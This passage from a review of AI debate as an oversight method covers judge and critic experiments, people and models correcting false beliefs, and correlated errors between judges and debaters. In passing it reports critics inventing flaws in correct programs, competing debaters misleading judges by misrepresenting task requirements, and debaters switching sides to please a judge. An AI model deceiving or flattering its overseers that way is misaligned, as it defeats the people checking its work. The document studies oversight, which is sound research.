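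The judge's mistake was to test the proposer's program against the proposer's own theory. However, the critic's specific claim was false and the judge was right to reject it, so this debate illustrates a poor critic at least as well as a credulous judge. (The paper's commentary says that the program fails at $n = 0$, but the full transcript shows that it handles that case correctly.)

### How much the judge contributes

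Elasky and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B, the model already serving as proposer and critic, judge the same debates in place of Qwen3.5-35B.

| Macro-F1 on code | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and critic's first assessment | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic and almost exactly as well with one, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. When the stronger judge also had the simpler prompt, the advantage fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance.

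Both judges ended up near the critic's own score of about 0.86, and on all three successful pairings the judge finished within 3 points of the critic. Using the critic's verdict directly would therefore have worked about as well. The usual reason to keep the judge is that a stronger model may not be trustworthy, so a weaker but trusted one should make the final decision. These experiments barely test the judge in that role, because the critic was told in its prompts that it would win by assessing the answer correctly.

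A later analysis by the same team found that, on code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is probably because the questions the critic gets wrong are harder. The team still concluded that much of the benefit probably came from judges adopting the verdict of a critic that was a better classifier than they were, despite instructions to verify everything. This is hard to reconcile with verification rates close to 100%, unless much of the checking did not affect the verdict.

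Telling a judge to be more sceptical does not reliably help. The original prompt included a requirement to trace an example and a warning that the proposer would be biased. Removing these and two related instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774. In one debate under the original prompt, both debaters had correctly accepted a program, but the judge wrote that the program would overwrite the last item of a list, which the line just above the one it cited prevents. For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered the scores, partly because the judge more often returned its verdict in an unreadable format.

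Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which left plenty of room for a critic to help. Newer models have since largely solved the collection. If one of them were the judge, a critic would probably help little on these puzzles, and showing any benefit would require harder ones.

### Rebuttals

Nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its first assessment. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and the differences in macro-F1 were within the noise. Earlier studies also found little benefit from extra rounds.

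The later speeches made the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, accept more often. They changed 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but its overall score did not improve.

There is a practical reason to drop rebuttals when the aim is only to label an answer. With the larger Qwen pairing, a full debate used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) per problem, while the answer, one critique and a verdict used about 31,000. But these debaters weren't trained to debate. Rebuttals might matter more if training had taught the proposer to hide its errors or the critic to invent errors.

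Critics already invent some flaws. They objected to a correct answer in 3.0% to 10.7% of the programming debates but in under 2% of the puzzle debates. This is probably because a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge that cannot run it, whereas anyone can check a false rule about a grid against the examples.

### Mathematics and unreliable answer keys

In June 2026 the team added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. They counted the first two pairings below as successes for debate because it beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points. Debate compares less favorably with giving the judge the answer alone.

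| Macro-F1 on mathematics | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first assessment | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, with Qwen3.5-35B as judge | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, with gpt-oss-20B as judge | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3-4B as judge | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In mathematics, letting the proposer argue for its answer made every judge worse. For gpt-oss-20B, adding a critic just brought the judge back to how well it did with no arguments. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with a critic than with no arguments. In the three original successes, adding the critic's first assessment to the bare answer raised macro-F1 by 14 to 18.5 points, so the critic also helped there compared with no arguments.

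The original paper left out mathematics because a correct final number can hide bad reasoning. In one pilot debate, the critic approved a correct answer after accepting the argument's key step without proof.

Faulty answer keys can also make debate look worse than it is. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks, judges accepted wrong answers 90% of the time with debate and 30% when they saw the answer alone. The team blamed the tests. An automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. In one flagged task, programs had to produce a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day, but the test expected one entry too few. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, but both failed the test. The explanation is plausible, though it came from researchers explaining an unwelcome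 result. It also means the clearest evidence for critics comes from tasks chosen because a program can check the answer, which are the tasks that need a judge least.

### Critics that are free to agree

Some readers objected that this procedure is no longer debate as the 2018 proposal described it, because the critic gains nothing by attacking a good answer and both sides can win. They argued that the experiments test an elaborate grading method and do not show what happens when each side tries only to win. The team accepted that its version was not adversarial but defended it as the fairest comparison with a consultant that chooses its own answer. It planned to train models under both these rules and adversarial ones.

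Some evidence suggests that the cooperative version works better with untrained models. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task. In the competitive version, each debater had to defend an assigned verdict. In the cooperative version, debaters were prompted to supply missing evidence, concede good points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. The main measure was F2, which gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms.

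Over ten runs, four pairs of models scored 12 to 37 points higher when they cooperated than when they competed. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone, 83.5 when it cooperated with Llama 3.1 70B, and 62.1 when the two competed. Competing debaters misled the judge by misrepresenting the task's requirements and making overconfident claims.

Cooperation's advantage over working alone was much smaller. It added 2.6 and 2.1 points when the debaters were about equally capable. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone. F2 also penalizes false alarms less than missed mistakes. On one task, the cooperative pair's published scores imply that it caught every mistake but that more than a third of its alarms were false.

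The comparison of the two styles is also imperfect, because the cooperative pairs debated only when their initial answers differed. When Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to the competitive version, its scores rose but stayed below those of the cooperative version. A larger limitation for this question is that the judge was the same model as the first debater, so the experiment did not test a weaker judge supervising a stronger system.

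Irving and colleagues wanted competitive rules under which even a model whose only goal was winning would expose the other side's errors. Their case didn't rest on competition improving the work of well-behaved models. A prompt that asks for cooperation works only on models that follow it, and a developer who could count on a powerful model to follow such a prompt would have much less need for a judge.

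### When the judge falls further behind

All five pairings in the 2026 experiments put a judge against a somewhat stronger relative from the same company. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap widens. They ran three-round debates with many combinations of judge and debater and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. The chance that the judge picks the correct side is then

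$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_D - E_J)/400}}$$

where $E_J$ is the judge's rating as a judge and $E_D$ is the debaters' rating as debaters. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general capability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but they were no harder to judge when they debated. Results were similar on two of the other three question sets. On the third, a set of yes-or-no questions, general capability made little difference in either role.

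Stronger debaters did not fool the judge more often, which seems encouraging, but a judge much weaker than the debaters may still be a poor judge. From their fitted curves, Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% when the strongest system is 400 Arena points above the first overseer, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate even allows for intermediate overseers, with each model checking a slightly stronger one that then checks the next.

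The 51.7% figure is a linear extrapolation, and Arena votes partly reflect style. A single measure of general capability may also describe the gap poorly. Gemini 3 Flash's solve rate on puzzles was 50 percentage points below its debaters', yet it still benefited from a critic, whereas gpt-oss-20B was within 9 points of its debaters on code and gained nothing. The Gemini judge could check claims about puzzles it could not have solved. A judge too far behind its debaters to check their claims can rely only on what they say.

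## Can a debate correct a judge that starts out wrong?

In two studies, people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one after 35% and 45% of debates. A single AI adviser corrected them about as often. Debate still led to better verdicts overall, because far fewer people gave up a right answer after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Results for language model judges were mixed.

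Earlier experiments hardly tested this. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues began almost undecided because they hadn't read the stories being debated. Someone supervising an AI system often already has an opinion about the subject, and that opinion may be wrong.

### False beliefs about ten technologies

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten technologies and discoveries, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Each topic has a true general belief and a false one. For aircraft, the true belief is that people have built planes that fly faster than sound, and the false one is that nobody has managed this reliably.

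The specific claims follow from the general beliefs. One true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false claim paired with it is that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and then concluded that they weren't viable. No domain expert checked the claims.

Each judge first chose a specific claim and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn and no hidden text. Each debater had to build its case on the matching general belief. In the aircraft debate, one side cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Requiring debaters to argue from these beliefs kept them from drifting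 towards the same position, but it made the dishonest side deny facts that some judges might know.

The human judges were online participants who each saw only one debate or consultancy and were told not to look anything up. About half held the true general belief about their topic, and the other half held the false one.

### How people changed their minds

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who held the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who held the true one. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

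An accuracy of 57.6% is still poor, since random guessing would average 50%. If all 92 judges had guessed, their accuracy would be at least that far from 50% about one time in six. Some of the improvement could also come from confusion, because people who start at 20% accuracy and then guess at random will move towards 50%.

The stronger evidence comes from who changed their answers. After a debate, 35% of those who had been wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who had been right. Random guessing would have moved both groups equally. After a consultancy, the rates were 41% and 44%, so the consultant changed people's minds about as often when they had been wrong as when they had been right.

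Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carries over to related claims, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

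### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half of whom held mainstream views about it. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The claims were more specific than these beliefs. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

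GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite a mix of reliable and unreliable web pages. The judges could question it but could not open the pages. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

The published percentages in both studies allow a count of the judges who switched.

| Study and condition | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
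|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Neither study shows debate correcting more mistaken judges than consultancy does. Debate's advantage, shown in the last column, is that people who were right at first mostly stayed right.

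The COVID-19 study also shows how persuasive a single consultant can be. When the consultant argued for the truth, it persuaded 75% of the judges who had been wrong. When it argued for a falsehood, it persuaded 51% of the judges who had been right. In a debate, a judge who starts out right also hears someone defend the right answer.

This comparison depends on a consultant that argues for the wrong answer about half the time. If persuasion rates stayed the same, a consultant that was right 90% of the time would correct about 69% of mistaken judges and mislead about 14% of those who were right, which is at least as good as debate on both counts. But when that consultant was wrong, it would still mislead about half of the judges who disagreed with it, and oversight is meant to catch those cases.

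Part of debate's advantage over consultancy in the COVID-19 study may come from how Rahman and colleagues chose the judges. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Carro and colleagues used different people in each condition and found the same pattern, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

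### Strong beliefs and false beliefs

Before the debates, the sceptics in the COVID-19 study judged 62.0% of the claims correctly, compared with 64.2% for people with mainstream views, so they did not really start out wrong. Both groups gained about seven points. Someone can believe that the virus came from a laboratory and still judge a claim about cloth masks correctly. In the technology study, the false general belief directly supported the false claim, and 80% of the people who held that belief chose the false claim before the debate.

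After consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group and by 4.7 in the sceptical group, and the smaller gap was not statistically significant. A test of whether beliefs changed the effect of debate was also inconclusive (p = 0.13), so the difference between the groups may be noise.

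Neither study tested many people who held a strong false belief about the claim under debate. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and the people with false beliefs in their main debate condition began with an average confidence of only 61 out of 100. The COVID-19 study provides the best evidence on confident mistakes. In that study, debate corrected 61.5% of wrong answers that judges had given with confidence of 40 or less, but only 33.3% of those given with confidence above 70. Carro and colleagues also saw larger gains among less confident judges, but the difference was only about four points and could be due to chance.

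The COVID-19 judges reached 70.1%, compared with 57.6% for people in the other study, and several differences could explain the gap. The COVID-19 judges started from a higher level, could ask questions and saw cited evidence. They also faced GPT-4o, which is older than Claude Opus 4.5 and perhaps less skilled at lying. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human verdicts on climate change, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

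### Eight model judges

Carro and colleagues had eight language models judge the technology debates, all of them weaker than the best available when the study appeared in October 2026. Each model judged with no assigned belief, with an assigned true belief and with an assigned false belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
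|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
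| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 was the only judge that clearly improved (p = 0.044), and Gemma was the only one that clearly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3 points, just short of significance (p = 0.068). It lost slightly more after consultancy, so having an opposing debater helped it little. The accuracy of the three small models at the bottom of the table depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

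The effect of debate varied among judges that were assigned a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but it still gave the wrong answer in four out of five debates. GPT-4o improved by nine points. GPT-5.2, the only judge that had clearly improved without an assigned belief, fell from 16.7% to 5.6% accuracy.

Taken alone, Sonnet 4's fall in accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% could be due to chance (p = 0.13). However, judges with false beliefs also became less accurate after the debate in all seven of the study's experiments with model-only panels, where each judge ruled alone before any discussion or vote. Most of those panels contained only copies of Sonnet 4. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Sonnet 4, raising its accuracy under a false belief from 11% to 21%. One possible reason is that a debate always includes a fluent argument for the judge's existing belief, while half of the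 consultants argue only against it. This can't fully explain the difference, because people with false beliefs became more accurate after reading debates from the same set.

### Why a judge that starts near 90% gains little

A judge that starts out right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from a debate, while a group of people who start at 41% can gain up to 59. The change in accuracy therefore understates how useful debate is to judges that start out accurate.

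The five larger models, with no assigned belief, gave 980 verdicts before the debates and got 115 of them wrong. After the debates, they corrected 42 of the 115, or 37%, which is close to the 35% for people. But they also abandoned 41 of their 865 right answers, or 5%, so they ended with only one more right answer than before.

| Judge, no assigned belief | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
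|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

These counts are small, and each claim appears about twice because the judges saw the arguments in both orders. They still weaken the contrast in the paper's title between people who correct themselves and models that do not. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 43% of its errors and made no new ones, although its accuracy rose by just three points. Sonnet 4 did judge less accurately after the debates, and its high starting score doesn't explain the decline.

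Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. People may never have heard of Concorde, while most of the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. This fits the earlier finding that debate helps model judges mainly when the debaters can quote a text that the judges can't see. In all these debates, one side argued for the truth, so the results don't cover errors that the debaters share with the judge.

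### Why an assigned belief may not behave like a real one

The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues had to assign false beliefs to get enough judges that started out wrong. They did this mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. This prompt stated the belief and instructed the model to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". After the debate, a second prompt instructed the judge to consider its earlier answer and not to use its general knowledge, but allowed it to change its answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

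This makes the results hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. A judge that keeps the false belief may only be following its instructions, and one that gives it up may be going back to the correct answer it would have given without them. A person who has never heard of Concorde has no correct answer to go back to. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 91.8% of the time with no assigned belief, so its rise from 3.5% to 20.2% doesn't necessarily mean that the arguments in the debate corrected it.

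The models' assigned beliefs were also firmer than people's beliefs. Before any debate, models chose the specific claim that matched their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Among those with false beliefs, Sonnet 4 reported an average confidence of 83, compared with 61 for people.

Carro and colleagues tried a less direct method on the three small models. They had each model answer questions as various characters, including a science sceptic with a fear of flying, and measured how its internal activity differed from normal. They then kept the activity in that direction from dropping below a set level. Llama chose the false claim 34% of the time and Qwen 37%, not much more than without the intervention. Gemma chose it 77% of the time, but characters meant to make Gemma better informed also lowered its accuracy, so the method may have damaged its knowledge in general.

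Assigned personas had a very different effect in the COVID-19 study. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 opinions of each human judge. In debates, GPT-4o's accuracy with these personas was 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 69.8% without a persona. The most likely explanation for the difference between the studies is that an opinion about vaccine safety rarely dictates a verdict on a specific claim, so GPT-4o could still use its own knowledge. That does not explain why its accuracy was higher with a persona.

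The personas also imitated the people poorly. In debates, GPT-4o reached the same verdict as the matching person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% of the time without one. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tests this kind of role-play by asking a model whether an argument would change someone's mind. The model answers both as that person and as an outside observer, and each answer is compared with the person's real reaction. Doing the same with debate judges would show how much the role-play itself affects the verdict.

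A model's real beliefs can also be hard to override. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested models that grade answers against a supplied reference answer. The graders often followed their own knowledge when the reference contradicted it, but graded reliably when a replacement reference matched what they believed. Nobody argued with these graders, so the experiment does not show whether a debate would have changed their minds. But it suggests that a real false belief can override an instruction, whereas an assigned belief is itself an instruction. The 115 mistakes that the five larger models made without an assigned belief are therefore better evidence about real errors than the thousands of verdicts under assigned beliefs.

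### Keeping only the confident verdicts

If judges know when they are unsure, a supervisor can discard their doubtful verdicts. Carro and colleagues tried this with people who had read a debate, including some who would later discuss it in a group. Without a filter, 61.3% of the verdicts were right. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy to 74.0%. A threshold of 85 raised it to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

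Out of 1,000 verdicts, the stricter filter would keep 276, of which 207 (75%) would be right and 69 wrong. About 56% of the 724 discarded verdicts would be right, so the filter separates better verdicts from worse ones. It is better suited to training, where a developer can skip doubtful questions, than to someone who needs an answer to every question.

Filtering worked much better in the story debates run by Khan and colleagues, whose judges were more accurate to begin with and saw verified quotations. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, keeping only the most confident verdicts raised accuracy by just four points. Accuracy varied more from judge to judge. Every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time, and the top two made no mistakes in 36 debates. Ranking judges by the same verdicts that are used to score them exaggerates the benefit of choosing good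 ones, but a supervisor could instead rank them on test questions with known answers.

After consultancy, a judge's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the technology study, people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after they heard a consultant, but their accuracy didn't improve. Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Consultancy worsened the score from 0.266 to 0.335. Debate improved it from 0.272 to 0.231, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%.

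Filtering out low-confidence verdicts would do harm when judges have been assigned a false belief. Carro and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts from the panel experiments, using the answers each judge gave before any discussion. When the judges had a true belief, they were more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time. When they had a false belief, this happened only 10% to 37% of the time, so a filter would mostly remove the right verdicts. Gemma's confidence was of little use under any condition because it always averaged above 93, even when fewer than half of its verdicts were right.

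## What if the judge shares the debaters' blind spots?

A debate is least likely to help on questions where the debaters and the judge share a blind spot, meaning that they tend to make the same mistake. Most debate experiments give one side the correct answer to defend, so they provide little evidence about this case. Shared blind spots are probably common, since two language models that both get an exam question wrong choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing at random.

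### How a wrong answer survives a debate

Suppose in the lease example, both debaters and the judge wrongly believe that schedules at the back of a lease aren't binding. If the debaters choose their own sides, both will say the tenant can sublet and quote clause 14. Nobody will mention the schedule, so the judge will never hear the correct answer.

If the experimenter assigns the sides, one debater has to argue that she can't sublet. It will probably find the schedule, because it has to quote something. But it doesn't believe the schedule is binding, so it may not look for the line on the first page that makes the schedules part of the lease. The judge then gets the correct answer supported by a weak argument.

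A debater that quotes both passages can still lose, because the judge may be confident enough in its own view to dismiss them. A better debater can supply an argument that nobody has made, but the judge may still reject it.

Judges can reject correct refutations. Gemini Pro 1.5 did so in Kenton and colleagues' logic debates, where it judged copies of itself. But a judge can also reach the right verdict when neither debater argues for it, if it is free to reject the only answer the debaters offer. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, both debaters endorsed a faulty program, and the judge rejected it after testing an input of its own.

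### Can a debater argue well for something it does not believe?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which rewording didn't change any model's answer. The four models then debated one another for three rounds, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the debates with simultaneous turns, each model argued both sides of every question.

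The results are mixed on whether a debater is at a disadvantage when it has to defend a truth it doesn't accept. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing the model's beliefs, it consistently preferred the ones that went against those beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

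The judge's own opinions may explain the conflict. Haiku judged each question 24 times in the simultaneous debates and picked the same side in an average of 84.5% of those judgements, regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues concluded that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if they argued just as well against them.

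This is only indirect evidence about factual questions. A model can write a clear case for either side of a moral dilemma, but it can't point out an error in a proof unless it detects the error. The experiment also couldn't measure judge accuracy, because its questions had no official answers.

In some debates in the 2025 study, models could also choose which side to argue. When the researchers first described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, the models frequently switched to the view they expected the judge to hold. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own view. If both debaters were free to choose and wanted only to win, both might therefore defend the judge's mistake, even if they knew the correct answer.

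### What a correlation between errors does

Suppose, hypothetically, that the debaters agree on a wrong answer to 20% of questions and that the judge, working alone, gets 30% wrong. If their errors are independent, the debaters and the judge are all wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of questions. Working alone, the judge would correctly answer 70% of the questions that the debaters get wrong.

If the errors overlap, the judge knows better less often. Let $d$ be the debaters' error rate, $j$ the judge's error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. Then

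$$P(\text{both wrong}) = dj + \rho\sqrt{d(1-d)\,j(1-j)}$$

The correlation is the same statistic as the MCC, but it compares the judge's errors with the debaters' errors instead of verdicts with the truth. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%.

| Correlation between errors | Debaters and judge both wrong | Judge wrong when the debaters are wrong | Judge wrong when the debaters are right |
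|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 53% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 76% | 19% |
| 0.76 (the maximum here) | 20.0% | 100% | 13% |

If the debaters get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, a judge that is 70% accurate overall and whose errors are independent of theirs would answer 140 of those 200 correctly. A judge with the same overall accuracy, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the debaters' errors, would answer only 48 correctly. Testing each judge alone would not reveal this difference.

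The formula uses the judge's answers from before the debate, and the debate is supposed to change some of them. The judge may therefore do better than the table suggests if one side argues for the truth, or worse if both sides argue for the same false answer.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the judge and the debaters favour the same wrong answer. If both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, their answers must be the same, but when a question has many possible answers, a judge that favours a different wrong answer still has a reason to reject the debaters' answer.

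Finally, the debaters' and judge's errors can be correlated because some questions are harder for both, even if they share no misconceptions. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the debaters get none of these wrong while the judge gets 10% wrong. On the hard half, they get 40% and 50% wrong. The overall error rates are still 20% and 30%, and the correlation is 0.22 if the errors are independent within each half. The cause of the correlation matters because a judge with a firm misconception may reject a good argument that an unsure judge might accept. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected a much smaller share of people's confident mistakes than of their hesitant ones.

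### When most models hold the same misconception

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) proves a related result about models that exchange answers without a judge. In its framework, each model reads the question and the other models' latest responses, then infers the idea behind them, called a latent concept. The model weights each concept by its prior belief in that concept and by how well the concept fits the question. It then multiplies that weight by the probability of each response it has read, given that concept.

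Suppose a model starts out favouring the true concept over a false one by 3 to 1, and each response it reads is twice as likely under the false one. After five responses, the odds are 32 to 3 in favour of the false concept. This calculation treats each response as a separate piece of evidence, even if they all repeat an error from the same training data.

Estornell and Liu say that a model has a misconception if a false concept seems to fit most questions about the true concept better than the true one does. They prove that the expected proportion of correct answers in the final round falls as more models have the same misconception. They also prove that if all the models are copies of one model, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows. They argue that adding other models probably won't fix a shared misconception because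 the training data of different models overlap so much.

Neither theorem covers a separate judge. Both also assume that once a model has settled on a concept, the question and the other responses no longer influence what it writes. A judge that rereads the lease, or traces a program line by line, does not fit this assumption. The theorems better describe a judge that takes agreement between two debaters as confirmation.

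As one remedy, Estornell and Liu propose passing on only the responses that differ most from one another. They prove that this makes the models less likely to converge on the false answer when at least half of them share the misconception. But selecting for variety can only preserve a correct response that some model has already given.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and the other by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

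| | Stanford's HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if the models come from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if they share a base architecture | No data | 7.6 points |

The last two rows come from a regression that also accounts for the models' accuracy. Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between that pair.

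Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers include tempting wrong answers. Two people who don't know an answer would probably also agree more than a third of the time. The figures therefore show that models' errors coincide, but they overstate how much of this comes from how developers build models.

These percentages are not correlations and can't go directly into the formula, but they can help estimate something it leaves out, which is how often the judge and debaters give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own, the correlation is 0.5, and the wrong answers match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Out of every 100 answers, the judge then accepts 9.1 of the debaters' 20 wrong ones, or about 45%. It rejects the rest, though often because it chose a different wrong answer. It also accepts 65 of the 80 right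 answers, so it scores the debaters at 74% when their true accuracy is 80%.

Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and underrated models that were more accurate. So a weak judge may give strong debaters low grades overall and still accept the errors it shares with them.

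A third dataset uses a task closer to judging. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings for 450 of the pairings with human ratings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors, measured as differences from the human ratings, was about 0.65, higher than the 0.5 in the example. However, both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so any quirk in that rating makes the errors look more alike.

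### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, based on the probabilities they assign to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two, if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for unrelated models, 1 for complete agreement, and negative for models that agree less than expected by chance.

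For example, if the debaters are treated as one model with a 20% error rate and the judge has a 30% error rate, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + (0.2 × 0.3)/3 = 0.58. This assumes that each question has four options and each model puts all its probability on one of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on about 74% of all questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.39. If they always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, CAPA would be 0.53, but the ordinary correlation of errors would still be 0.5.

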